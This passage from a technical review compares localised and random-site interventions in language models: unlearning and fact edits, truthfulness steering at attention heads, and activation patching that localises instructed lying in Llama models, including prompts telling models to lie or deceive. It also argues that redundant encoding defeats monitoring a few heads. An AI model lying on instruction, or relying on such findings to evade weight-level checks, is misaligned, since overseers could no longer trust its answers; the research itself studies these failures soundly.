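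The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so for that dataset they used path patching, which alters what one component sends to another along a single route and leaves the other routes unchanged. They first patched the direct route from each head and MLP block to the output, and the components with large effects formed the extraction set. They then patched the routes from MLP blocks into that set. They classed a block as a lookup component if this changed the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one by more than 0.02.

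### Results on rephrased questions

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the chosen components and froze everything else. The training loss had three parts:

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\text{target}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{general}}$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ rewards a new, false answer in an edit and penalises the true answer in unlearning. The other two terms preserve the remaining facts and the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The experiments compared training the lookup components with training components chosen by causal tracing and attribution patching, random components, all MLP blocks, or every component without localisation. The lookup, traced and random sets had the same number of parameters.

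In one task, the model had to unlearn that basketball players play basketball. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which should be low in the first two columns and high in the last two. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
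| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| All components | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Editing the components chosen by attribution patching appears to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picks basketball in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. The lookup edit carries over to the multiple-choice format, but so does training with no localisation, which lowers the MMLU score by about two points. The lookup edit's 11.0% is below the 25% expected from guessing evenly among four options, which may partly reflect a learned habit of avoiding the word "basketball" rather than more complete forgetting. The random control is of little help because training those components removed almost nothing even on the original prompt.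 Guo and colleagues had also tuned the learning rate for lookup, causal tracing and unlocalised training, but reused the causal-tracing rate for the random components.

Their editing experiments provide better evidence. They randomly reassigned 16 or 64 athletes, drawn from all three sports, to one of the two wrong sports, so that the model could not succeed by avoiding a single word. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple choice, where the model chose the new sport over 40% more often than with the other methods. On CounterFact, again with 16 or 64 facts, the lookup edits did best on multiple choice and affected similar facts slightly less. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the team edited the facts in four successive batches, where editing random components did better. The choice of components made little difference when the task was to reassign every player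 of one sport to golf.

### Durability under further training

An edit that blocks the route from a stored fact to the output, but leaves the fact in the weights, can pass every immediate check. Some unlearning methods seem to work this way. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. They found that existing methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge.

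Relearning can test whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining never supplied those answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

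Guo and colleagues split their edited athletes into halves and ran the same test. Retraining on one half recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half after causal-tracing edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits. However, their appendix reports that unlocalised training and training on all MLP blocks, random components or random MLP blocks were all "competitive" with lookup. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that lookup edits outperform causal-tracing edits than that they outperform edits without localisation. The other tasks did not separate the methods clearly. After the golf edits, models relearned the forgotten information completely whichever method was used, because learning that half the players play basketball suggests that the rest do too. On CounterFact, retraining recovered no more than 7% for any method.

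Probes gave similar results. After edits based on output tracing, a probe could still read an athlete's true sport in the early layers with almost 100% accuracy, while lookup edits left the least trace of it. This is partly because training a late component cannot change activations that the model computes earlier. However, in Gemma-2-9B, unlocalised training and training random MLP blocks did about as well as lookup edits.

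Relearning can reveal differences that other checks miss. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), paraphrases, a jailbreak prompt, worked examples and coarser rounding of the weights all failed to restore an unlearned model's knowledge. The paper describes the loss as reversible forgetting that only larger changes to the weights can undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods at points where the models had forgotten almost exactly the same amount, and finds that relearning still restored different amounts of held-out knowledge.

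However, resistance to relearning does not show that an edit changed the place where the knowledge is stored. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes relearning much slower without localising anything, by training a randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one. In a small transformer, *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) traces the resistance to attention components, which Guo and colleagues' lookup edits do not change.

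*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that retraining on text with the same sentence format as the forgotten material restores that material, even when the text is about other people or things, while text on the same topic in a different format does not. Both halves of the athlete test used the same sentence, so retraining may have restored the habit of completing it truthfully. That habit could not supply the sport of an athlete missing from the retraining data, so a fact that returns was still in the model. If a fact doesn't return, it may be gone or only more strongly suppressed.

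Activation patching can check unlearning without retraining. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) copies activations from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer, and measures whether the original can still produce the answer from them. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means the activations are as uninformative as those of a model that never learned the facts.

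### Matching the number of weights

Edits with the same number of trainable parameters can differ in size, since training may change some weights a lot and others hardly at all. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which they trained a mask that sets individual weights to zero, without otherwise changing the weights. A penalty kept the mask small, and they varied a threshold to get masks of different sizes within each set of components.

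Masking the traced components brought basketball answers to zero on the original prompt with far fewer masked weights, but only the lookup masks carried over to multiple choice. The same held for the edited athletes, where the lookup masks also did less damage to general ability. On CounterFact, the lookup masks preserved more of the other facts for a given amount of forgetting, but the team found no significant differences on paraphrases or neighbouring facts. The advantage in the sports tasks therefore doesn't come simply from changing more weights.

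The masks also show roughly which weights each method alters. With about 6 million weights masked on CounterFact, causal tracing had removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks and 0.13% of those in the lookup blocks, while attribution patching had removed 0.14% and 0.12%. Guo and colleagues take this as support for their view that output-based methods target extraction, but the differences are small. The contrast is clearer for the extraction heads, where attribution patching masked 0.60% of the weights and unlocalised masking 1.3%. Causal tracing also covered part of the lookup stage. For 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 36.4% of the lookup weights and 30.0% of the extraction MLP weights.

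### Location or knowledge of the mechanism

Knowing how recall works can improve an edit only by identifying a better place to make it, because training the same MLP blocks with the same settings would produce the same model however the blocks were chosen. It is still unclear whether finding those blocks requires an analysis of the mechanism or whether a simple rule would be enough. For the sports facts, the lookup set is a run of consecutive early MLP blocks. Guo and colleagues compared it with random MLP blocks and with all MLP blocks, but not with other runs of early blocks, which would be the most informative matched control.

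Other studies disagree about which depth is best. *KUDA* (2026) supports the focus on MLP blocks, since unlearning worked much better in layers where the MLP block had a strong causal effect than in layers where attention did. In *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), tracing peaked at the subject in the early layers of two Llama models, but editing there badly damaged general ability, so the method edits the middle layers. *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) favours later layers because unlearning there better resisted attempts to detect whether a text was in the training data. *FIT to Forget* (2026) warns that knowledge may be spread over several layers, so a very narrow edit can leave it recoverable. These methods also differ in their training objectives, and which layers work well may depend on the method.

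### Facts planted at a known site

If a localisation method fails to improve unlearning, it may have identified the wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by choosing which weights would store the knowledge.

The researchers first tested existing localisation methods on questions about invented authors. Each method selected 10% of the output vectors of MLP neurons, and the researchers measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention as an area under a curve, where higher is better. Random selections scored higher than all three localisation methods in both models, with 0.529 against 0.491 to 0.525 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.582 against 0.508 to 0.542 in OLMo2-7B.

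For the controlled experiment, they first taught a model the facts it should keep. They then taught it the facts it would later have to forget, changing only a random 10% of the neurons' output vectors. They ran unlearning either at that known site or at a different random site of the same size. Across four unlearning objectives and two models, no difference between the sites was statistically significant, with every p-value above 0.3. For one objective in Llama, the random site scored 0.625 and the true site 0.619. Training the random site could also reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the facts, about as well as training the true site could. A change elsewhere can evidently compensate for what the storage site contributes. All these measures describe the model straight after unlearning, so they do not show whether the two edits would last equally well.

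Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, some in the model's own weights and some in a LoRA adapter. Their locator scored 0.981 at identifying the storage site, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But unlearning through the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the better place to intervene matched the storage site in only 17 cases. In a broader comparison on questions about invented authors, random selection outperformed seven of nine other selection methods under both objectives tested. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers, where random masks and masks of supposedly important weights differed by only 0.6 percentage points on average on one standard dataset.

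The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from *LACUNA*, by Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), who planted personal details of invented people in models with one billion and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and confined each group's details to its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three kept. They then scored how well each method's changes picked out the weights holding the data to be forgotten. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT, scored 0.500, which is chance level. MemFlex, another localisation method, also scored 0.500. SimNPO, which may change any weight, scored 0.515, and an "oracle" that trained only the correct weights scored 0.915.

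The oracle also reproduced only 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten email addresses, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO and 63.2% for AlphaEdit. In the larger model, unlearning email addresses lowered MMLU by 28.8 points with SimNPO and by 1.5 points with the oracle. After further training on other people's details, the oracle leaked the fewest forgotten addresses. It had no such advantage over SimNPO on phone and driver's licence numbers.

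These results conflict less with Lee and colleagues' than they seem to. The oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO, and Boglioni and colleagues did not test the oracle's objective on a random set of weights of the same size. Their design also stored the facts to keep in different weights from the facts to forget, which makes a precise edit unusually safe. The benefit could therefore come from editing the correct location, from the objective, or from leaving the other groups' weights unchanged.

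The evidence up to late 2026 therefore supports Guo and colleagues' case against causal tracing more firmly than it supports localisation in general. Unlearning restricted to components chosen for their effect on the output often does worse than unlearning with no localisation, while unlearning restricted to lookup components does better on rephrased questions. No experiment reviewed here has shown that unlearning at a known storage site outlasts unlearning at a random site of the same size with the same objective. The use of planted facts also limits what we can conclude from these experiments about ordinary knowledge, since Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on facts added by later fine-tuning overestimate how robust unlearning is.

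The side effects of unlearning may depend less on where the removed knowledge is stored than on how entangled it is with the knowledge to be kept. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, then removed biology from each with the same three methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the best-separated models lost about four times less other knowledge under two methods and 1.3 times less under the third. The training that separated biology also concentrated it in a small set of weights, so the experiment does not fully isolate separation from location, although none of the methods used information about where biology was stored.

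## Truthfulness edits at chosen and random attention heads

Truthfulness affects answers on subjects as varied as law, diet and folklore, so it is less obvious that it has a specific location in a model than that a single association does, such as one about the Space Needle, which might be stored in a few weights. Yet in *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made a language model more truthful by shifting the outputs of a few dozen attention heads. The method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Wang and Veitch later replaced ITI's shifts with trained ones and found that randomly chosen heads often worked just as well.

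### Probing and shifting heads

Alpaca-7B, the model Wang and Veitch used, has 1,024 attention heads, with 32 in each of its 32 layers. To choose among them, researchers run the model on questions followed by either a true or a false answer and record each head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers. They then train a probe for each head to predict from this vector alone whether the answer was true. The heads with the most accurate probes become the candidate location. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads, and Wang and Veitch chose 16.

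At each chosen head, the researcher averages the outputs for true answers and subtracts the average for false ones. This gives a direction $u_h$, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it. While the model writes, the researcher shifts the head's output in that direction at every new token. Leaving out the MLP block and the rescaling, a layer then computes

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \sum_{h} W_h\,(o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h)$$

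where $o_h$ is the output of head $h$, and $W_h$ is the part of the layer's output matrix that carries those 128 numbers into the residual stream. The shift is zero at heads outside the chosen set. The probes are the only thing the researcher trains, and the edit itself has just two settings to tune, the strength $\alpha$ and the number of heads.

Li and colleagues also found that shifting every head made the model no more truthful than shifting just the chosen ones, which seemed to support the idea that the chosen heads were special.

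### The first comparison with random heads

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers each. Wang and Veitch used 60% of the questions for training. They had the model write its own answers to test questions, and two fine-tuned judge models rated these for truthfulness and informativeness. The main score multiplies the two averages, which can slightly overstate how often a model's answers are both true and informative. If half its answers were true but uninformative and the other half informative but false, it would score 0.25 even though no answer was both.

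For the control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed ITI's vectors for each set, and tried a range of strengths. The probed heads scored significantly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. With only 16 random sets, a p-value this small must also depend on the size of the gap and on assumptions about how the scores vary.

A more serious weakness, which Wang and Veitch point out, is that ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. When a probe does badly on a head, that head's output is much the same for true and false answers, so the difference between the two averages is mostly noise. The random heads may have failed because they received poor vectors.

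### Training the best edit at a given head

A fairer comparison would use the best possible edit for each set of heads. Wang and Veitch searched for these edits by training on pairs of true and false answers to the same question. They used IPO (identity policy optimisation), which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

IPO starts from the goal of producing answers that win comparisons against answers from some fixed source, with a penalty, weighted by $\tau$, for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, the best model for this goal is

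$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ wins. For a true answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, taking logarithms and subtracting removes the unknown constant:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}=\frac{p(y^+)-p(y^-)}{\tau}$$

Suppose the source gives each of the two answers half the time, the true one always beats the false one, and an answer ties with itself. Then $p(y^+)$ is 3/4 and $p(y^-)$ is 1/4, so the right-hand side is $1/(2\tau)$. IPO trains the model $\pi_\phi$ towards this value on every pair:

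$$\min_\phi\ \sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+|x_i)}-\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^-|x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-|x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Wang and Veitch print "argmax" here, but the squared loss should be minimised. At $\tau=0.1$, the smallest value they tried, the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the edit multiplies the odds of the true answer over the false one by $e^5$, or about 148. At $\tau=0.5$, the largest, the factor is about 2.7. The loss penalises overshooting the target as much as undershooting it, which discourages unnecessarily large changes to the model.

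To find out how much any edit could achieve, they first trained a rank-one adapter on the attention output matrix of every layer. They call this fine-tuning the entire model, though the original weights stayed frozen. The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness was nearly perfect, far better than ITI's.

The remaining problem was to confine such an adapter to particular heads. A rank-one adapter adds the product of two trained vectors, $dg^\top$, to a layer's output matrix $W$. If $o$ contains the outputs of the layer's 32 heads placed end to end, then

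$$(W+dg^\top)\,o = Wo+(g^\top o)\,d$$

The adapter adds a fixed direction $d$ to the residual stream, with a strength $g^\top o$ that varies with the input. This is close to what ITI does, but $d$ belongs to the stream, where the heads' contributions have already merged, so no part of it belongs to any one head. Wang and Veitch therefore wrote the direction as $Wd$ instead:

$$(W+Wdg^\top)\,o=\sum_h W_h\left(o_h+(g^\top o)\,d_h\right)$$

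If $W$ is invertible, this loses no generality, since every direction in the stream equals $W$ times some vector. The vector $d$ splits into 32 pieces of 128 numbers, one for each head, and fixing $d_h$ at zero for the unchosen heads confines the edit to the chosen ones. ITI's formula has $\sigma_h u_h$ in place of $d_h$ and the constant $\alpha$ in place of $g^\top o$.

The edit writes only to its target heads, but the vector $g$ reads from all 32 heads in the layer, so even the strength of a single-head edit can depend on the other heads. A single-head edit trains 4,224 numbers, compared with 262,144 for the adapters in all 32 layers.

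### Random heads catch up

At the 16 probed heads, the optimised edit far outperformed ITI and did about as well as the adapters in every layer. But when Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of edit at the random sets of heads from the earlier comparison, the results were often just as good. This weakens what would otherwise have been excellent evidence for localisation.

An optimiser might be able to produce almost any behaviour by editing sixteen heads, so they also drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each. Five of these edits performed as well as the adapters in every layer, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the 24 are typical, about a fifth of the model's 1,024 heads would work, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 430. Edits at the other 19 heads did worse, so location still made some difference,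 but probe accuracy did not identify the heads that worked.

Heads and layers all write to the same residual stream, which is probably why truthfulness edits work at so many heads and why ROME can edit a fact at many layers. If a direction in the stream leads later layers to produce more careful answers, an edit can add that direction through any earlier head whose output matrix can write something close to it.

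### From several working heads to weak evidence

A successful edit is evidence that a behaviour is encoded at a location only to the extent that success is more likely if the behaviour is encoded there than if it is not. Optimised edits at random sets of 16 heads often succeed, and there is no reason to think that each of those sets encodes truthfulness. An edit at the probed set was therefore likely to succeed whether or not truthfulness is encoded there. For this reason, Wang and Veitch conclude that such edits provide "little to no evidence" of encoding.

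Editing a single head can provide somewhat stronger evidence. About one random head in five worked, so success at a head chosen in advance could still multiply the odds of the claim by up to five. For single heads, Wang and Veitch instead object that several can each produce the full effect, so none of them can be the one place responsible for it.

Even if no single location is unique, the model could still encode truthfulness redundantly in dozens of heads. That redundancy would still defeat the purpose of monitoring a few heads, because an operator would miss a change that entered through others. Wang and Veitch argue that monitoring requires the location to be unique, or at least necessary. They did not test necessity, because all their edits add something to a head and none removes its normal contribution.

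They also extend the conclusion to every behaviour and every method of choosing locations. One counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit cannot establish localisation by itself. In other cases, how weak the evidence is depends on how often edits at random locations also succeed, which researchers have to measure each time. The rate was high for facts edited with ROME, which Hase and colleagues could install at almost any layer. Lee and colleagues found much the same for unlearning.

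### Trained and untrained edits as evidence

A defender of ITI could reply that the optimised edit is the wrong test because, with thousands of free parameters and a training target, it may install truthfulness at a head that had no role in it before. Edits at random heads would then succeed because the optimiser is powerful, and ITI's cruder vectors, which come from the model's own activations, would be better evidence of how the model works.

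*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) supports the premise with evidence from a related method, distributed alignment search. This method learns a direction within a component's state and copies only the part of the state along that direction from one run to another. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared its effect with that of copying the whole state, which involves no learning. In one example, a small Qwen model judged a film review, and they measured the log odds of "terrible" over "great". Copying a single learned direction in the last state before the output shifted the log odds three times as far as replacing the entire review did.

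Copying part of a state can have a larger effect than copying all of it when the rest of the state has the opposite effect. As a hypothetical example, if one direction contributes +3 to the log odds and everything else contributes −2, copying the whole state will change the log odds by 1, while copying only that direction will change them by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up in this way. A training objective that rewards larger effects will therefore tend to find a part that excludes whatever counteracts it. Inside the network, learned directions had effects even at some sites where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained towards the effect that the network itself produces.

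Wang and Veitch's edit is less constrained than this, because it can add any vector that the head's output matrix can write, even one the model never produces. IPO has a fixed target, but the researcher sets it through $\tau$, and it is unrelated to what the head normally contributes. The defender is therefore right that an optimised edit reveals little about a head's ordinary role. That also applies to optimised edits at the probed heads, so the reply doesn't restore their value as evidence.

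In the first comparison, ITI's own vectors worked at the probed heads and mostly failed at random ones. That contrast could still count as evidence, because success is more informative when an edit can fail. But the noise in the random heads' vectors remains a problem, and ITI's edits are large. At the strength of 15 that Li and colleagues chose, ITI moves each head's output 15 standard deviations along the chosen direction, well outside the model's normal range. A better test would use vectors of equal quality at all the heads and keep the shifts within that range.

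### Multiple-choice scores

Under optimised edits, the probed heads kept one advantage over random heads, a slightly higher score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, though the gap was smaller than under ITI. As the benchmark's creators explain in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, the original scoring selects the prepared answer that the model rates most probable. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may be special for what the model "knows" about a fixed set of answers, even if they are not special for controlling what it writes. They do not regard the result as rigorous evidence of localisation in that sense either.

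An earlier experiment found a larger advantage on the same kind of score. In *LoFiT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) trained a constant offset for each chosen head, using about 3% of the heads in each model. They compared four ways of choosing heads: at random, by ITI's probes, by taking all the heads in layers that a probe had ranked highly, and by their own method, which first trains a scaling factor on every head and keeps the heads with the largest factors. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA in per cent.

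| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads from best-probed layers | ITI's probed heads | LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 31.5 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

In Llama 2-7B, the probed heads beat random ones by more than ten points. In the other two models, random heads produced over 90% of the probed heads' gain. Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy was worse than choosing heads at random in two of the three models, and in Llama 2-13B it barely changed the score. Heads chosen for a different task could also do worse than random ones. Location clearly affects how well these offsets work, but much of the improvement doesn't depend on it. Yin and colleagues also evaluated free text, where their edit raised Llama 2-7B's combined score for truth and informativeness from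 33.1 to 58.9, but they did not include random heads in that test.

It is also somewhat unclear what the probes detect. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as length, hedging and negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A head with an accurate probe may therefore respond partly to the style of an answer, and an edit there could favour prepared answers in that style. This might explain some of the probed heads' advantage on multiple choice, though nobody appears to have tested it on these heads.

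### Later experiments on heads

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) applied ITI's approach to two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They studied a form of sycophancy in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. Steering the heads whose probes were most accurate raised accuracy after the objection from 42.6% to 53.6% in Gemma and from 37.2% to 49.3% in Llama. Telling the model to stay truthful raised accuracy to about 48% in both.

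Probes on Gemma's MLP blocks reached 97.3% accuracy, yet steering there lowered post-objection accuracy to 39.6%, whereas a random direction at the same site raised it to 45.1%. Probe accuracy was evidently a poor guide to the effect of steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reported similarly mixed results in speech models, where the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was essentially zero in one setting and 0.64 in another.

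Genadi and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is localised to a sparse set of middle-layer heads. Their control replaced the probe's direction with random directions, which shows that the direction matters. It did not test whether the same intervention would have worked at other heads, the comparison that undermined the case for ITI's heads.

Under other kinds of edit, chosen heads have sometimes worked clearly better than random ones. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reports that steering 1 to 12 chosen heads in models that work with images improved their judgements of where objects are relative to one another. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains. The chosen heads also had more effect than random ones on general questions about images, so the edits were not very specific.

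*The Point of No Return* (2026) offers a comparison closer to truthfulness. It uses no trained vector, and instead patches activations from honest runs into heads chosen on separate validation data. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced deception by 57.6%, compared with 10.4% for random heads and 12.4% for random heads from the same layers. Random heads therefore did much worse than chosen ones with real activations, whereas they had done as well with Wang and Veitch's trained edits. But patching the chosen heads with activations from mismatched runs still reduced deception by 32.5%, so more than half the effect did not depend on using activations from the corresponding honest run.

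## Honest activations patched into a lying model

Activation patching involves no training, so an optimiser cannot build a new route to the right answer, as it could in the trained edits that worked at random heads. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) applied patching to lying in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, three years before *The Point of No Return*. They told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to answer honestly in one run and to lie in another, then copied attention-head outputs from the honest run into the lying one. Patching a few dozen heads was enough to make the lying model answer correctly most of the time. It is less clear whether those heads are involved in deception or only in reading an instruction to answer falsely.

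### From five layers to 46 heads

The model had to judge simple statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. The researchers kept only statements that a much smaller model had judged correctly and confidently, so that the larger model's wrong answers would rarely be due to ignorance. They also began each reply with words such as "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", because otherwise the model often wrote filler before "True". With the best prompts, accuracy was above 95% in honest runs and below 5% in lying runs. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lying model must have computed the correct answer and then reversed it.

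Campbell and colleagues patched all the heads in five neighbouring layers at a time, over the last 25 token positions. Patching layers 19 to 23, out of 80, raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then left out each of the 320 heads in those layers in turn, patching the rest, and measured how far accuracy fell on 50 statements about science. It fell for only 46 heads, or 0.9% of all the heads in the model.

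Patching only these 46 heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of science statements, compared with 64% for all 320, perhaps because some of the other heads push the model away from the honest answer. However, the search discards heads that can substitute for each other, so the 46 may not include every head involved.

The table shows how well the patch transferred to other instructions. Each cell gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the six topics, in per cent.

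| Instruction in the lying run | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer (used to choose the heads) | 3.1–19.7 | 40.2–83.0 | 9.3–48.2 |
| Answer in a lying manner | 0.8–19.4 | 89.0–99.1 | 32.7–79.1 |
| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 1.6–12.6 | 36.7–78.0 | 3.9–35.4 |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 2.3–30.2 | 54.0–97.7 | 62.8–95.3 |

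In the second row, the patched model was nearly as accurate as the honest one, even though its instruction played no part in choosing the heads. In the last row, patching honest outputs into the 46 heads largely stopped the model from lying, but patching lying outputs into the same heads did not make the honest model lie. The lying outputs lowered its accuracy by 25 to 27 points on science and animals and changed it by 8 points or less on the other topics, and it still answered more than 60% of statements correctly on every topic. For that instruction, the heads seem necessary but not sufficient for lying.

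Scores near 50% need caution, because a patch that made the model answer "False" to everything would score about that. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found almost exactly this problem in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer wrongly and ablated 16 features, directions that a separate network had extracted from its activations. This changed 90 of 800 answers, but 86 of the changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy did not rise above its starting level of 40%. Patching the 46 heads clearly does more than make the model answer "False" where accuracy exceeds 90%, but the 63% for whole layers is weaker evidence than the rise from 2% suggests.

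Campbell and colleagues report no comparison with random sets of 46 heads. They found that the patch has to cover many tokens. Patching the final token alone raised accuracy on science statements from 4.4% to only 8.8%, while patching the last 15 tokens raised it to 70.4%. Much of the heads' effect must therefore come from tokens before the position where the model answers.

### What the honest run supplies

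In an idealised version of the experiment, the model has to represent whether the statement is true, whether to lie, and which answer to give. Both runs contain the same statement, so patching a head that carries only the statement's truth would change nothing. A successful patch could be transferring either the instruction to be honest or the finished answer. Patching in honest activations from a statement with the opposite truth value would distinguish these possibilities.

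| What the patched heads carry | Honest activations from the same statement | Honest activations from an opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Whether to lie | Right answer | Right answer |
| Which answer to give | Right answer | Wrong answer |

In the top row, the model receives the wrong truth value, reverses it as instructed, and gives the right answer. Campbell and colleagues' experiment corresponds to the middle column, which does not distinguish between the lower two rows. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the heads carry a "truth" bit, an "intent" bit or something closer to the answer tokens.

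Their probe results are also inconclusive. Some probes trained to recognise true statements in honest runs were about 90% accurate in lying runs up to around layer 23, but accuracy fell as low as 10% in later layers. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23. But the truth and the answer always agree in an honest run, so a probe trained on honest runs may have learned to detect either. If it detects the answer, it will fail in lying runs even if the model still represents the truth.

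*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 at detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals, far below chance (0.5). A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the bit, but the model had evidently not lost the true answer. Jayabahu also changed the letters that stood for each answer on every trial, which separates the answer's meaning from the token the model writes. Patching experiments on lying could use the same control.

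### Later work on an eight-billion-parameter Llama

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, used ablation to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Much of the relevant computation happens at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. When the researchers converted the residual stream at these tokens into word predictions, candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the model began to answer.

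They then blocked attention between particular tokens, in windows of five layers. The formatting tokens take in information from the subject, "Australia", around layer 10, and from the word "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer takes in the result around layer 13. Disrupting any of these steps made the model worse at lying. Zeroing 12 of its 1,024 heads, chosen for how much they reduced lying, brought false answers down to about the model's error rate when it isn't asked to lie. With 20 heads zeroed, a model told to make up untruthful answers described Jeff Bezos as the founder of Amazon, rather than as a cook from New Orleans.

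These results suggest that the model becomes truthful at least partly because it no longer receives the instruction to lie. If some layers carry the word "lie" to the place where the model prepares its answer, blocking them has much the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reported patching in the opposite direction in the same model. The researchers replaced head outputs in the honest run with average outputs from lying runs. The heads with the largest effects were concentrated in layers 13 to 15, close to the layers Huan and colleagues had identified. Patching a handful of them produced most of the effect on the answers, while patching the same number of random heads had almost no effect. If the researchers averaged over both true and false statements, the average cannot carry the answer to any particular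 one, so the effect must come from something the lying runs share, such as the instruction.

Yang and colleagues mainly studied how the model's representation of truth changes from layer to layer. At each layer, they subtracted average activations for false statements from those for true ones. The resulting direction was almost the same in honest and lying runs in early layers, but the two directions began to rotate apart at about layer 9 and were nearly opposite in late layers. Patching the top heads changed both the model's answers and this rotation. They conclude only that the answers and the rotation have a common cause.

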